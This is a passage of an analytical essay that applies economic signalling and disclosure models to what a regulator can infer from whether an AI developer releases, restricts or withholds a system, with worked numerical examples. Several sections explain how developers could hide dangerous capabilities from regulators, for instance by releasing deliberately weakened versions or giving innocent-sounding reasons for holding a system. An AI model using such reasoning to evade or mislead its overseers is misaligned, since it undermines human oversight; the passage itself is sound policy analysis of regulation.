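# What release decisions reveal to a regulator about an AI developer's private knowledge of capabilities

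## What the developer knows and what the regulator can see

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic know more about their systems than the governments that oversee them. A developer has unpublished test results and versions of its systems that no outsider has tried. A regulator, meaning any public body that can set terms for a developer by licence, order or inspection, has little of this information. But it can see whether the developer releases a system, restricts it, delays it or keeps it for its own staff. Since the 1970s, economists have developed a theory of situations in which one party tries to infer another's private information from its conduct. That theory can help a regulator decide what to conclude when a company has a new system and does not release it.

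Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show why it is hard to infer a model's capabilities from a decision to withhold it. In late September OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. A model can overstep its instructions without having any new dangerous ability, so this decision, if one takes the company at its word, is weak evidence about capability. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models (the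 most advanced ones) for internal use. In that account, the companies hold models back because the models are powerful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further reason for delay. He disclosed that the company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and he attributed this to work on security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he denied a security incident had caused the delay. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An outsider who saw only that no product had been released could not tell these cases apart.

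### Capability, type and release decision

*Capability* means what an AI system can do when used well, including things its developer has not made public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "system" to mean a trained model together with its surroundings, such as the databases it can search and the prompts that steer it, because these strongly affect what the system can do. One system may therefore be more capable than another that uses the same model.

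Game theorists call a player's private information its *type*. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples below use only two types of developer. A developer is *strong* if its system has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks, and *ordinary* if not. Real developers differ in many other ways, such as how cautious they are, how short of money, or how far ahead of their rivals, and some of these differences also affect what they release.

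A *release decision* is the developer's observable choice to release a system fully, release it to selected users, release a weakened version, or *hold* it, which means keeping it from outside users whether or not staff use it. In June 2026 Anthropic was using two of these options at once. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* explains, but Fable 5 has safeguards for wide public use, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos 5 for trusted organisations. In the same month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, after showing the government what the models could do. A regulator can infer a developer's private knowledge from a release decision only to the extent that the developer based the decision on that knowledge, so the government learned little from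 a restriction it had itself requested.

*Internal use*, or internal deployment, is the use of a system inside the company that built it. A company may use a held system this way well before any customer has access. Mills reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using a research model from the Claude family that the company had not released. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their best systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them, because a system that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. If they are right, strong developers will hold systems for commercial reasons as well as safety reasons.

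A regulator can learn from a developer's decision to hold back a system only if it knows the system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. The problem is partly circular, because a regulator often needs authority over a developer before it can demand the facts that would establish that authority. The examples that follow assume that the regulator knows of the system from an announcement, a leak or a legally required report.

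### Private knowledge, and its limits

A regulator lacks access to much of what a developer knows about its model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, lists seven things that developers have and outsiders lack. They include the model itself, the training data, internal documents explaining design choices, logs of how people use the system, and the computing power and tools needed for serious testing. A regulator that had only the model would therefore still know much less than the developer. Some of the secrecy is legitimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property, competitive position and security. But those details are also relevant to how dangerous a model is, because filtering the data can stop a model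 from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

Developers publish a lot, including some reports of several hundred pages, but they choose what goes in. Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). To remedy this, he proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The gaps are even wider for systems in internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what such systems can do, what the company uses them for, what safety measures apply and who is in charge of them.

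A less obvious part of the developer's advantage is skill at *elicitation*, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Test results depend heavily on it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general-assistant tasks under three scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software defect are counted as failures rather than excluded. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which makes the comparison less exact. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this.

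ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a starker case, on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is really a claim about a test configuration. For a regulator, a published score is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a measurement, and the developer may well know of a higher score.

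The developer may also not know what its model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's staff were "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on that benchmark until they found that two settings tripled them. OpenAI had better access to the model than anyone else, yet it had misjudged what the model could do on that test. A release decision can convey at most what the developer knows, so when the developer is wrong, a regulator that correctly infers the developer's view will be wrong too.

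### How one observation changes a belief

The regulator's *belief* is the probability it gives to the developer being strong. Its belief before an observation is the *prior*, and its belief afterwards the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the prior is 0.3, that a strong developer releases with probability 0.8 and that an ordinary one releases with probability 0.4. (A strong system makes a better product, so its owner may be keener to sell it.) Now imagine 100 such developers. Thirty are strong, and 24 of these release. Seventy are ordinary, and 28 of these release. Of the 52 releases, 24 come from strong developers, so after seeing a release the regulator should believe

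P(strong | release) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

Of the 48 developers that hold, only 6 are strong. The posterior probability that a developer is strong, given that it holds, is therefore 6/48, or 0.125, which makes a hold reassuring in this example.

Nothing in the rule requires that. If strong developers are the reluctant ones, because they fear what their systems might do or prefer to keep them for research, the same observation points the other way:

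| Probability of release, by type | Belief after a release | Belief after a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong 0.8, ordinary 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.125 |
| Strong 0.6, ordinary 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strong 0.4, ordinary 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

How much a regulator can learn from an action depends on how much more often one type of developer takes it than the other. A regulator that has no view on this cannot conclude anything from a hold, even a striking one.

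The posteriors also obey a constraint. In the first row the regulator expects a release with probability 0.52 and a hold with probability 0.48, and

0.52 × 0.46 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.30

The equality is exact with the unrounded 24/52 in place of 0.46. The posteriors always average to the prior, so if one possible observation would raise the regulator's belief, another must lower it. An official who would read a release as proof of recklessness and a hold as proof that the company is hiding something has made a mistake, because no consistent set of probabilities supports both reactions. The average equals the prior only when it is calculated from the regulator's own uncertainty about the developer. If the developer is in fact strong, the expected posterior is 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.125, or about 0.39; if it is ordinary, the expected posterior is about 0.26. Observation therefore moves the regulator's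 belief towards the truth on average, even though the regulator cannot predict the direction beforehand.

The developer's own errors also limit what the regulator can learn. Suppose the developer's tests catch a dangerous capability in eight of every ten systems that have one and never raise a false alarm, and that the regulator can see the developer's conclusions directly. If the developer finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the regulator's probability that the system has a dangerous capability from 0.3 to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. The remaining risk comes from capabilities the tests miss, so more candour from the developer would not reduce it.

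### Why the probabilities depend on who is watching

The developer chooses its release policy knowing that the regulator will draw conclusions from it. We have so far treated the release probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 as facts like the error rates of a medical test, but those error rates are different because a virus does not change its behaviour when a doctor will read the result.

Suppose the regulator orders a costly inspection whenever its belief exceeds 0.4. With the original numbers, it inspects after every release and never after a hold. A strong developer that foresees this has a reason to release less often. If it cuts its release rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the belief after a release drops to 0.39, and a regulator that has noticed the change stops inspecting. The developer then no longer has a reason to limit its releases, so its rate rises again. Ordinary developers also adjust, because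 they would face inspections for a capability they do not have. The regulator's belief and the developers' behaviour therefore have to be worked out together, since each depends on the other.

Game theory deals with this circularity by looking for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a strategy for each player, from which neither gains by departing, and beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In a signalling game, an informed sender acts first and an uninformed receiver responds. Here the developer is the sender, its release decision is the message, and the regulator is the receiver. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out the standard equilibrium conditions for such games. The receiver must have some belief after every message it might see, and must respond in the best way given that belief. If at least one type of sender chooses the message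 in equilibrium, the belief must come from Bayes' rule. The sender must choose the best message given how the receiver will respond.

Equilibria differ in how much they reveal. In a *separating* equilibrium the types act differently, so if strong developers always hold and ordinary ones always release, a single observation moves the regulator's belief to 1 or 0. In a *pooling* equilibrium the types act alike. If both always release, the regulator learns nothing from a release and its belief stays at 0.3. If a developer unexpectedly held, Bayes' rule would give no answer, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. How the regulator would interpret a hold still matters a great deal, because fear of a bad interpretation may be what keeps both types releasing. In a *partly revealing* equilibrium the types' behavior overlaps, as in the first row of the table, and the regulator ends up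 better informed but unsure. Which equilibrium arises depends on what each type stands to gain and lose, so the probabilities in the table cannot determine it.

No published model appears to cover exactly this game between a regulator and an AI developer with private knowledge of its capabilities, but some come close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games from the study of war to two states, one of which privately knows whether it would use a decisive lead in AI against the other's sovereignty. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of an AI system as a game. The game's capability parameters can't be observed directly, which is also the regulator's difficulty, so the paper uses a panel of language models to estimate them from benchmark results. General theorems about signalling apply to AI developers only where the theorems' assumptions hold, which needs checking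 case by case.

This kind of monitoring raises three questions. How much does one release decision reveal about the developer's private knowledge? After watching many decisions, will the regulator eventually learn what the developer knows, or can the developer hide it indefinitely? And how does anticipating the regulator's reaction change what the developer releases?

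## What a single release decision reveals

An employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, but it can see how much education the applicant has. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that education helps the employer judge productivity only if more productive applicants can get it with less money, time or effort. If education demanded the same of everyone, applicants facing the same wages would make the same choice regardless of ability, and the employer could not tell them apart by it. Likewise, a regulator can infer something about an AI developer from a hold only if strong and ordinary developers would lose or gain different amounts by holding.

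Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and it does not change anyone's output. The employer pays 2 to workers with at least some threshold amount y* and 1 to everyone else. Studying up to the threshold nets a less productive worker 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1, and nets a more productive worker 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

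This accuracy can be expensive. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. Even the productive workers may be worse off with signaling than without it. If the two groups are equal in size and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.5, but with a threshold of 1.2 the productive workers are left with 1.4.

Workers in Spence's model don't have to intend to signal. A worker who studies only for the wage still reveals her productivity, and a developer that holds back a system only for commercial reasons may still reveal its strength. Spence also noted that signaling costs can vary with one ability and not with another, so a signal may reveal only some abilities. Holding back a system might be good evidence that it can break into computer networks but no evidence about its knowledge of biology.

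In Spence's job market model, an employer hires people, learns how productive they are and corrects its beliefs. A regulator can do the same for released systems, because outsiders can test them, but rarely for held ones. If it wrongly believes that holds are harmless, it may never learn otherwise from experience.

### The single-crossing condition

Game theorists call the usual form of Spence's cost assumption *single crossing*. In Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024), from an MIT game theory course, a worker of productivity θ who receives wage a after education s has a payoff of a − s/θ. One more unit of education lowers the payoff by 1/θ, so a more productive worker will accept it for a smaller rise in pay. Whenever a less productive worker is willing to study more for some higher wage, a more productive worker therefore strictly prefers to do so. The name refers to curves that each join the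 combinations of education and pay that a worker finds equally good. Two such curves for workers of different productivity cross only once.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that under this condition the signalling game has an equilibrium in which the receiver learns the sender's type exactly, provided that the receiver also wants to treat higher types better. An AI regulator wants to treat strong developers more strictly. This gives a strong developer a reason to pass for an ordinary one, which makes full separation harder to get.

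When a developer can only release or hold, single crossing means that the same type gives up more by holding, however the regulator responds to a release.

### A game with one release decision

The following game and its numbers are invented, but the method of solving it is standard. A developer privately knows whether it is strong or ordinary and chooses to release its system or hold it. The regulator sees the choice and may then restrict a released system, for example by limiting who can use it, which costs either type of developer 7. It cannot restrict a held system (a later section changes this). The payoffs to the developer are:

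| | Release, no restriction | Release, then restriction | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A strong system earns more from customers and is also more useful to the company's own staff, so its developer still gets a payoff of 4 from holding it back. The regulator gains as much from restricting a strong developer's system as it loses from restricting an ordinary one's. It therefore restricts a release if it thinks the probability that the developer is strong is above one half, leaves the release alone if the probability is lower, and is indifferent at exactly one half.

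If the regulator restricts releases with probability r, a strong developer expects 10 − 7r from releasing and 4 from holding, so it prefers to release when r is below 6/7. An ordinary developer expects 8 − 7r from releasing and 1 from holding, so it prefers to release when r is below 1. For every r, the ordinary developer gains 1 more than the strong developer from releasing rather than holding, which is the single-crossing condition for this game.

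Suppose first that the prior is 0.3. If both types release, the regulator's belief after a release stays at 0.3, which is too low for it to restrict anything. The strong developer gets 10 from releasing and would get 4 from holding, while the ordinary developer gets 8 from releasing and would get 1 from holding. The regulator's belief after a hold does not matter, because it cannot act on a held system. No player gains by changing its choice, so this is an equilibrium, and the regulator learns nothing from the release.

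At a prior of 0.6 the same behaviour breaks down. If both types released, the regulator would believe 0.6 and restrict every release, and strong developers would hold, because 4 is better than 3. But strong developers cannot all hold either. Only ordinary developers would then release, the regulator would stop restricting, and a strong developer could earn 10 by releasing after all. In equilibrium, strong developers must therefore sometimes release and sometimes hold. They will do that only if the two actions pay the same:

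10 − 7r = 4, so r = 6/7.

The regulator, for its part, will restrict some releases and not others only if its belief after a release is exactly one half. If strong developers release with probability p and ordinary ones always release, this requires

0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4) = 1/2, so p = 2/3.

No developer can gain by changing its strategy, and neither can the regulator. A strong developer that releases gets 10 with probability 1/7 and 3 with probability 6/7, an average of 4, which is the same as it gets by holding. An ordinary developer that releases gets 8 with probability 1/7 and 1 with probability 6/7, an average of 2, which is better than the 1 it would get by holding. The regulator is indifferent after a release, so it cannot gain by restricting more or less often. Its beliefs also follow from what developers do. Of 100 developers, 60 are strong, and 40 of these release and 20 hold. All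 40 ordinary developers release. Half of the 80 releases therefore come from strong developers, as do all 20 holds. A release lowers the regulator's belief that the developer is strong from 0.6 to 0.5, and a hold raises it to 1.

This description can hold even if no developer decides at random. Strong companies may differ slightly in ways the regulator cannot see, so that two thirds find it worthwhile to release and the rest do not.

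### Why the hold is the alarming action

In this game, the cautious-looking act of holding a system back should worry a regulator, because the strong developer is the first to do it under threat of restrictions. The strong developer earns more from an unrestricted release than the ordinary one does, 10 against 8, but it gives up less by holding, 6 against 7, because its system is worth more inside the company.

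This conclusion depends on the value of internal use. If holding gave the strong developer a payoff of only 2, it would release and accept restriction for a payoff of 3. At a prior of 0.6, the regulator would restrict every release, and an ordinary developer would be indifferent between releasing and holding. Any hold would then come from an ordinary developer, so it would reassure the regulator. A regulator that wants to interpret a hold therefore needs some idea of what held systems are worth to their owners.

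The regulator becomes certain only about developers that hold their systems, and it has no power over held systems. It can act on released systems, but it is left at even odds about the developers that release them. This uncertainty hurts ordinary developers, whose expected payoff is 2, compared with 8 at the lower prior, although nothing about them has changed.

Developers hold more often when the regulator is more suspicious. At a prior of 0.9 that a developer is strong, only 10 of 100 developers are ordinary, so releases can be evenly split between strong and ordinary developers only if 10 strong developers release and the other 80 hold. A rise in holds may therefore reflect growing suspicion among regulators as well as growing capability among developers.

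### Unexpected actions

The game has a second equilibrium, at either prior, in which both types hold. Suppose the regulator would take any release as a sign of strength and restrict it. A strong developer would then get 3 from releasing and 4 from holding, and an ordinary one would get 1 either way, so neither gains by releasing. Because neither releases, the regulator's belief is never tested. Cho and Kreps (1987) observed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* that signalling games often have many equilibria for this reason, and they proposed restrictions on what the receiver may believe after an action that no sender takes in equilibrium.

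The best known of these is the *intuitive criterion*. It requires the receiver to assign zero probability to any type that could not gain from the unexpected action under any reasonable response by the receiver. The criterion has no effect in this game, because either type would gain from a release if the regulator did not intervene.

A stricter test, called D1 in Wolitzky, compares the regulator's responses that would make the unexpected action worthwhile for each type. A strong developer gains from an unexpected release if the regulator restricts with probability below 6/7, and an ordinary one gains if the probability is below 1. Any response that makes releasing at least as good as holding for the strong developer therefore makes it strictly better for the ordinary one. D1 then requires the regulator to attribute the release to an ordinary developer, so the regulator would not restrict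 it. Both types would then release, so the equilibrium in which both hold fails the test, while the ones solved above pass.

If a whole industry is holding its systems back, the first company to release is more likely to be the one with the least to gain from internal use, and the regulator should not assume that it has the most dangerous system. This claim is weaker than a theorem. The informal argument for the tests behind it imagines the deviating player making a speech that explains its action. Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make speeches, the model should include them.

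### When developers also differ in caution

So far developers have differed in only one way. In practice some companies would delay a system at the first sign of trouble, and others would release it and deal with problems later. Suppose there are four equally likely types, and take ten developers of each, with invented probabilities of holding:

| Type | Probability of a hold | Holds | Releases |
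|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, cautious | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Strong, bold | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary, cautious | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ordinary, bold | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |

Of the 16 holds, 11 come from strong developers and 12 from cautious ones. A hold therefore raises the regulator's probability that the developer is strong from 0.5 to 0.69, and that it is cautious from 0.5 to 0.75. In this example, a hold is better evidence of the developer's caution than of its system's strength.

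A regulator that already knows a company's temperament can interpret a hold more accurately. If the company is cautious, a hold raises the regulator's belief that the system is strong to 9/12, or 0.75. If the company is bold, the belief stays at 0.5, because bold developers are equally likely to hold strong and ordinary systems. A release by a cautious company is strong evidence that its system is ordinary, which is true of 7 in 8 such releases.

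If the regulator most fears developers that are both strong and bold, a hold is reassuring, even though it raises the probability that the developer is strong. A quarter of all developers are strong and bold, but only 2 of the 16 that hold are, compared with 8 of the 24 that release.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this kind of confusion in general. The people in their model differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can depart from it. An observer sees only the action they take. Frankel and Kartik find that when people have more to gain from a higher action, the action reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. Caution is a different trait from gaming ability, but in both cases the observer sees a single action that depends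 on two hidden traits.

The effect is easy to see in the simple equation that Frankel and Kartik use in their follow-up work:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the observed action, η the natural action and γ the person's gaming ability. β is how strongly the decision-maker reacts to x, and m is how easy the action is to manipulate. For AI, x could be how tightly a developer limits access to a new system, and η how tightly it would limit access if no regulator were watching. Suppose m is 1, and η and γ are unrelated and vary equally across developers. If the regulator ignores x, all the variation in x comes from natural actions. Their share falls to 80% when β is 0.5, 50% when β is 1 and 20% when β is 2. The rest comes from differences in developers' gaming ability.

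This is a reason to expect release decisions to become less informative about capability as more depends on them. Frankel and Kartik's first paper adds that when more people observe an action, the existing observers can learn less from it. Investors, customers and rival companies watch what AI developers release. If a tightly restricted launch impresses investors because it suggests a powerful system, companies have a reason to restrict ordinary systems too, and the regulator then learns less from a restriction.

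### Other reasons to hold a system

In the solved game ordinary developers had no good reason to hold, which is why a hold removed all doubt. Real ones have several. Suppose, at the prior of 0.6, that a quarter of ordinary developers hold for some reason unconnected with the regulator. Of the 40 ordinary developers, 10 now hold and 30 release. For the regulator to stay indifferent after a release, 30 strong developers must release as well, and the other 30 hold. The regulator sees 40 holds, of which 30 come from strong developers, so its belief after a hold is 0.75 instead of 1. If the share of ordinary developers with such a reason is b, the belief after a hold is

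(0.2 + 0.4b) / (0.2 + 0.8b).

This is 0.86 when b is 0.1 and 0.67 when b is 0.5. The number of strong developers with the same reason does not appear in the formula because, within limits, a strong developer that would have held anyway replaces one that held to avoid restriction. The regulator should therefore judge how far an innocent explanation weakens the inference by how often that explanation applies to ordinary developers.

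A developer may hold back a new system because it is short of computing power. Serving the system to the public takes chips that the company may need for training or for existing customers. Ordinary developers run short as easily as strong ones, so where shortages are common, holding back a system is much weaker evidence of strong capabilities. This explanation is also one of the easier ones to check, since a regulator can ask how many chips a company has and how it uses them.

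A developer may also hold a large model because it costs more to run than customers will pay. Larger models are often more capable, so this reason probably applies to strong developers more often. Suppose that half of strong systems and 30% of ordinary ones are too expensive to sell, and that developers release everything else without regard to the regulator. A hold then raises the regulator's belief that the system is strong from 0.6 to 0.71, even though no developer in this example holds a system because it is dangerous.

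A company may also hold back a model for fear of copying, since competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers. This fear grows with the quality of the system, but a better system is not necessarily a more dangerous one. A company may want to protect a system that is merely very good at translation or accounting. If half of ordinary developers have this worry, the formula gives a belief of 0.67 after a hold, not much above the prior. Secrecy also makes the company's explanation harder to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a country that wants to keep rivals from learning how to build more capable systems will find it harder to prove what its own systems cannot do.

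The value of internal use is the reason for holding a system that is most closely tied to strength, and it made a hold alarming in the solved game. But if ordinary systems are also valuable internally, a hold may not reveal strength. AI systems already help to develop their successors, and a system may be a good research assistant without being able to attack a well-defended network. Suppose an ordinary system is worth 3 to its developer when held, instead of 1. At a prior of 0.6, the regulator would restrict releases if both types released. Both would then prefer to hold, since the strong developer gets 4 from holding and 3 from a restricted release, while the ordinary one gets 3 from holding and 1 from a restricted release. No equilibrium with any releases remains, so both types hold and the regulator's belief stays at 0.6.

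Holds will become more common and less informative if internal use becomes valuable for nearly all advanced systems, but they will become stronger evidence of danger if it becomes valuable mainly for the most dangerous ones. Stix and colleagues forecast that companies will keep more of their best systems in-house. We can't tell from this forecast which will happen, because the best systems for research may not be the most dangerous.

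A developer's stated reason for holding back a system is weak evidence unless a false statement would harm the company, because a strong developer would give the regulator whichever reason sounded most innocent.

### Signals of capability and signals of restraint

A developer under suspicion may try to show that it would not misuse a dangerous system, whether or not it has one. This signal of restraint works differently from a signal of capability. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about states, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the signaler bears the cost and whether its later conduct can change that cost. The last column gives illustrative examples for AI developers that are not from the paper.

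| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Effect of later conduct | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The developer pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to use a system for certain work, with a fine for doing so |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Sales lost while it holds a system |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Annual fees for outside evaluators |
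| Reducible cost | Now | The developer recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit that the regulator returns after some years of good conduct |

Sunk costs are the kind of cost most like education in Spence's model, and the paper finds them badly suited to showing restraint. Education works as a signal in Spence's market because it costs more productive workers less, but a reckless developer gains more than a restrained one from being believed to be restrained. Suppose the regulator's trust is worth 5 to a restrained developer and 9 to a reckless one that plans to exploit it. Both will pay a sunk cost of 4, and only the reckless one will pay 6. No sunk cost is one that only the restrained developer would pay. The same is true of installment costs, which the developer also pays whatever it does later.

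A hold is partly a sunk cost of this kind. In the game above, a strong developer gives up 6 by holding and an ordinary one gives up 7, so the developer whose restraint matters most loses the least by holding. A regulator should therefore be slow to treat lost sales as proof of good intentions.

Tying hands and reducible costs can succeed where the others fail, because they punish misconduct itself. Suppose the reckless developer earns 5 if it wins the regulator's trust and then behaves well, and 4 more if it exploits that trust. A penalty above 4 would make it behave. Both types will then make the promise and keep it. The regulator still can't tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, as long as it can detect a breach and collect the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this second route to credibility as shaping a state's choices rather than conveying information about what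 it wants.

The paper raises two problems that affect even these signals. First, the gains from misconduct may grow. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to an actor that AI has made far richer or more powerful. Second, intentions change when the people in charge are replaced or when power changes them. A board that was cautious last month may now have a new chief executive. Evidence of capability lasts longer than evidence of intentions. A system that could break into a network last month can still do so, as long as the company keeps a copy and the network's defences have not improved.

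Companies are in some ways an easier case than states. According to the paper, reputation is unlikely to hold back a state with overwhelming power, since other states might no longer be able to punish it. An AI developer is normally subject to a government whose courts can enforce a fine or keep a deposit. The regulator may also need less than full proof. The paper argues that a rival unsure of a state's capabilities and intentions may need only enough reassurance to keep it from drastic action. Similarly, a regulator might intervene only when it thinks the probability that a developer is reckless exceeds 0.5. If its initial estimate is 0.55, it needs only a little evidence against recklessness to leave the developer alone.

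A developer could go further and remove the dangerous capability rather than restrain it. The paper calls such measures foreclosure guarantees and notes that an outsider would have to verify both that the known systems lack the capability and that no unknown system has it. When a company releases a weakened version of a system, outside testers can help verify the first condition by examining that version. But they learn nothing from it about the original, which the company may still be using internally.

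## What a release can prove and what silence implies

In Spence's model, an employer can infer something about a worker's productivity from a diploma only because of the effort and expense of earning it. A released AI system is more direct evidence, because outsiders can use it and see some of what it can do. Economists study this kind of evidence in models of *disclosure*, where the informed party cannot lie but may say nothing or tell only part of the truth. The best-known result of these models is that rational observers eventually learn everything the informed party knows, but it rests on strong assumptions, most of which are doubtful for AI.

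### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a man who sells apples in closed boxes. Only he knows how many apples are in each box. He can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later, but he can be vague. Suppose he says that a box holds at least six. If it held more, he would have said so and charged more, so buyers infer that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box he says nothing about is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with his words, he does best to state the exact number.

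The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose a developer's own test results are scored from 0 to 1 by how reassuring they are, with all scores equally likely, and the regulator treats a developer better the higher it believes the score to be. If the regulator reads silence as an average score of 0.5, every developer with a score above 0.5 will publish. The silent developers then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too, and the average among the rest drops to 0.125. This process, called *unravelling*, continues until the regulator reads silence as a score of 0.

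Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for what he calls a persuasion game, and one of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In his proof, no seller accepts an estimate lower than his full evidence would justify, because he could show the evidence instead. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Every seller therefore gets the estimate that full disclosure would have given him.

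Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience of the seller; they only have to work out who would want to keep quiet. This reasoning would greatly help a regulator faced with systems that developers have not released. But it works only if outsiders can verify the evidence, the observer knows it exists, disclosure is free, the observer is sceptical enough about silence, and everyone agrees on which news is good.

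### A release proves a minimum

A release can prove that a developer has at least a certain level of capability, but it cannot prove that the developer has no more. A system that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can. Failure proves very little, because a developer can easily weaken performance on purpose by training the model to refuse, taking away a tool or choosing poor settings, which OpenAI did by accident with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a perfect test of the released system would not show whether the developer has a stronger one it hasn't released.

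Customers only need proof that a system meets a minimum level of capability. They want capable systems, so the developer with the most capable one shows what it can do, which gives the next best a reason to do the same, and so on, as in the apple example. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability wants evidence that the developer lacks it, so an ordinary developer would be expected to disclose first. But a strong developer can match anything the ordinary one demonstrates by releasing a weakened version of its own system. The ordinary developer therefore can't prove that it lacks the capability, and the unravelling stops at the first step.

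A modest release cannot prove that a developer is ordinary, but it may still shift the regulator's belief if strong and ordinary developers differ in how readily they make such releases. A strong developer can prove its strength whenever it likes, sometimes without a release, for instance by publishing a mathematical proof that others can check.

Grossman's paper also suggests an option for sellers who cannot prove their quality, such as a lawyer who would have to explain the history of all his cases. The lawyer can offer to charge much less if he loses. This guarantee depends on an outcome that both sides can observe, and it costs a bad lawyer more than a good one. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee has something to hide.

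A developer could similarly agree to pay a penalty if anyone later shows that it had the dangerous capability all along. Suppose the penalty is 50, and signing spares the developer a restriction that would cost it 7. A strong developer that puts the chance of discovery at 0.2 expects to pay 10, so it refuses. An ordinary developer lacks the capability and expects to pay nothing, so it signs. If the chance is 0.1, the strong developer expects to pay only 5, so it signs too. The guarantee is therefore informative only if outsiders are fairly likely to discover the truth eventually. It also works only if developers know what their systems can do, as Grossman's sellers know their products. A developer that is unsure what its model can do may refuse to sign even if the model is harmless.

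### Results the regulator does not know about

Developers can also publish the results of their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Even if the tests are thorough and outsiders can check the records, the unravelling argument holds only if the regulator knows that there are results to publish. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

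Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold news that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present Dye's model in which outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any news. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so one with bad news can keep quiet and pass for ignorant.

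For AI, suppose that a developer has test results with probability q. If it has them, x is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it publishes any result above a cutoff c. The regulator hears nothing in two cases. With probability 1 − q the developer has no results, and the regulator's best estimate of x is then 1/2. With probability qc the developer has results below the cutoff, which average c/2. The estimate after silence is therefore

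((1 − q)/2 + qc²/2) / ((1 − q) + qc).

A developer whose result is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing, which gives an estimate of c, and silence. Setting the expression equal to c and rearranging gives

qc² + 2(1 − q)c − (1 − q) = 0, so c = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

Any developer with a result above c gains by publishing it and any developer with a lower one gains by hiding it, so no one wants to depart from the cutoff. Out of 100 developers:

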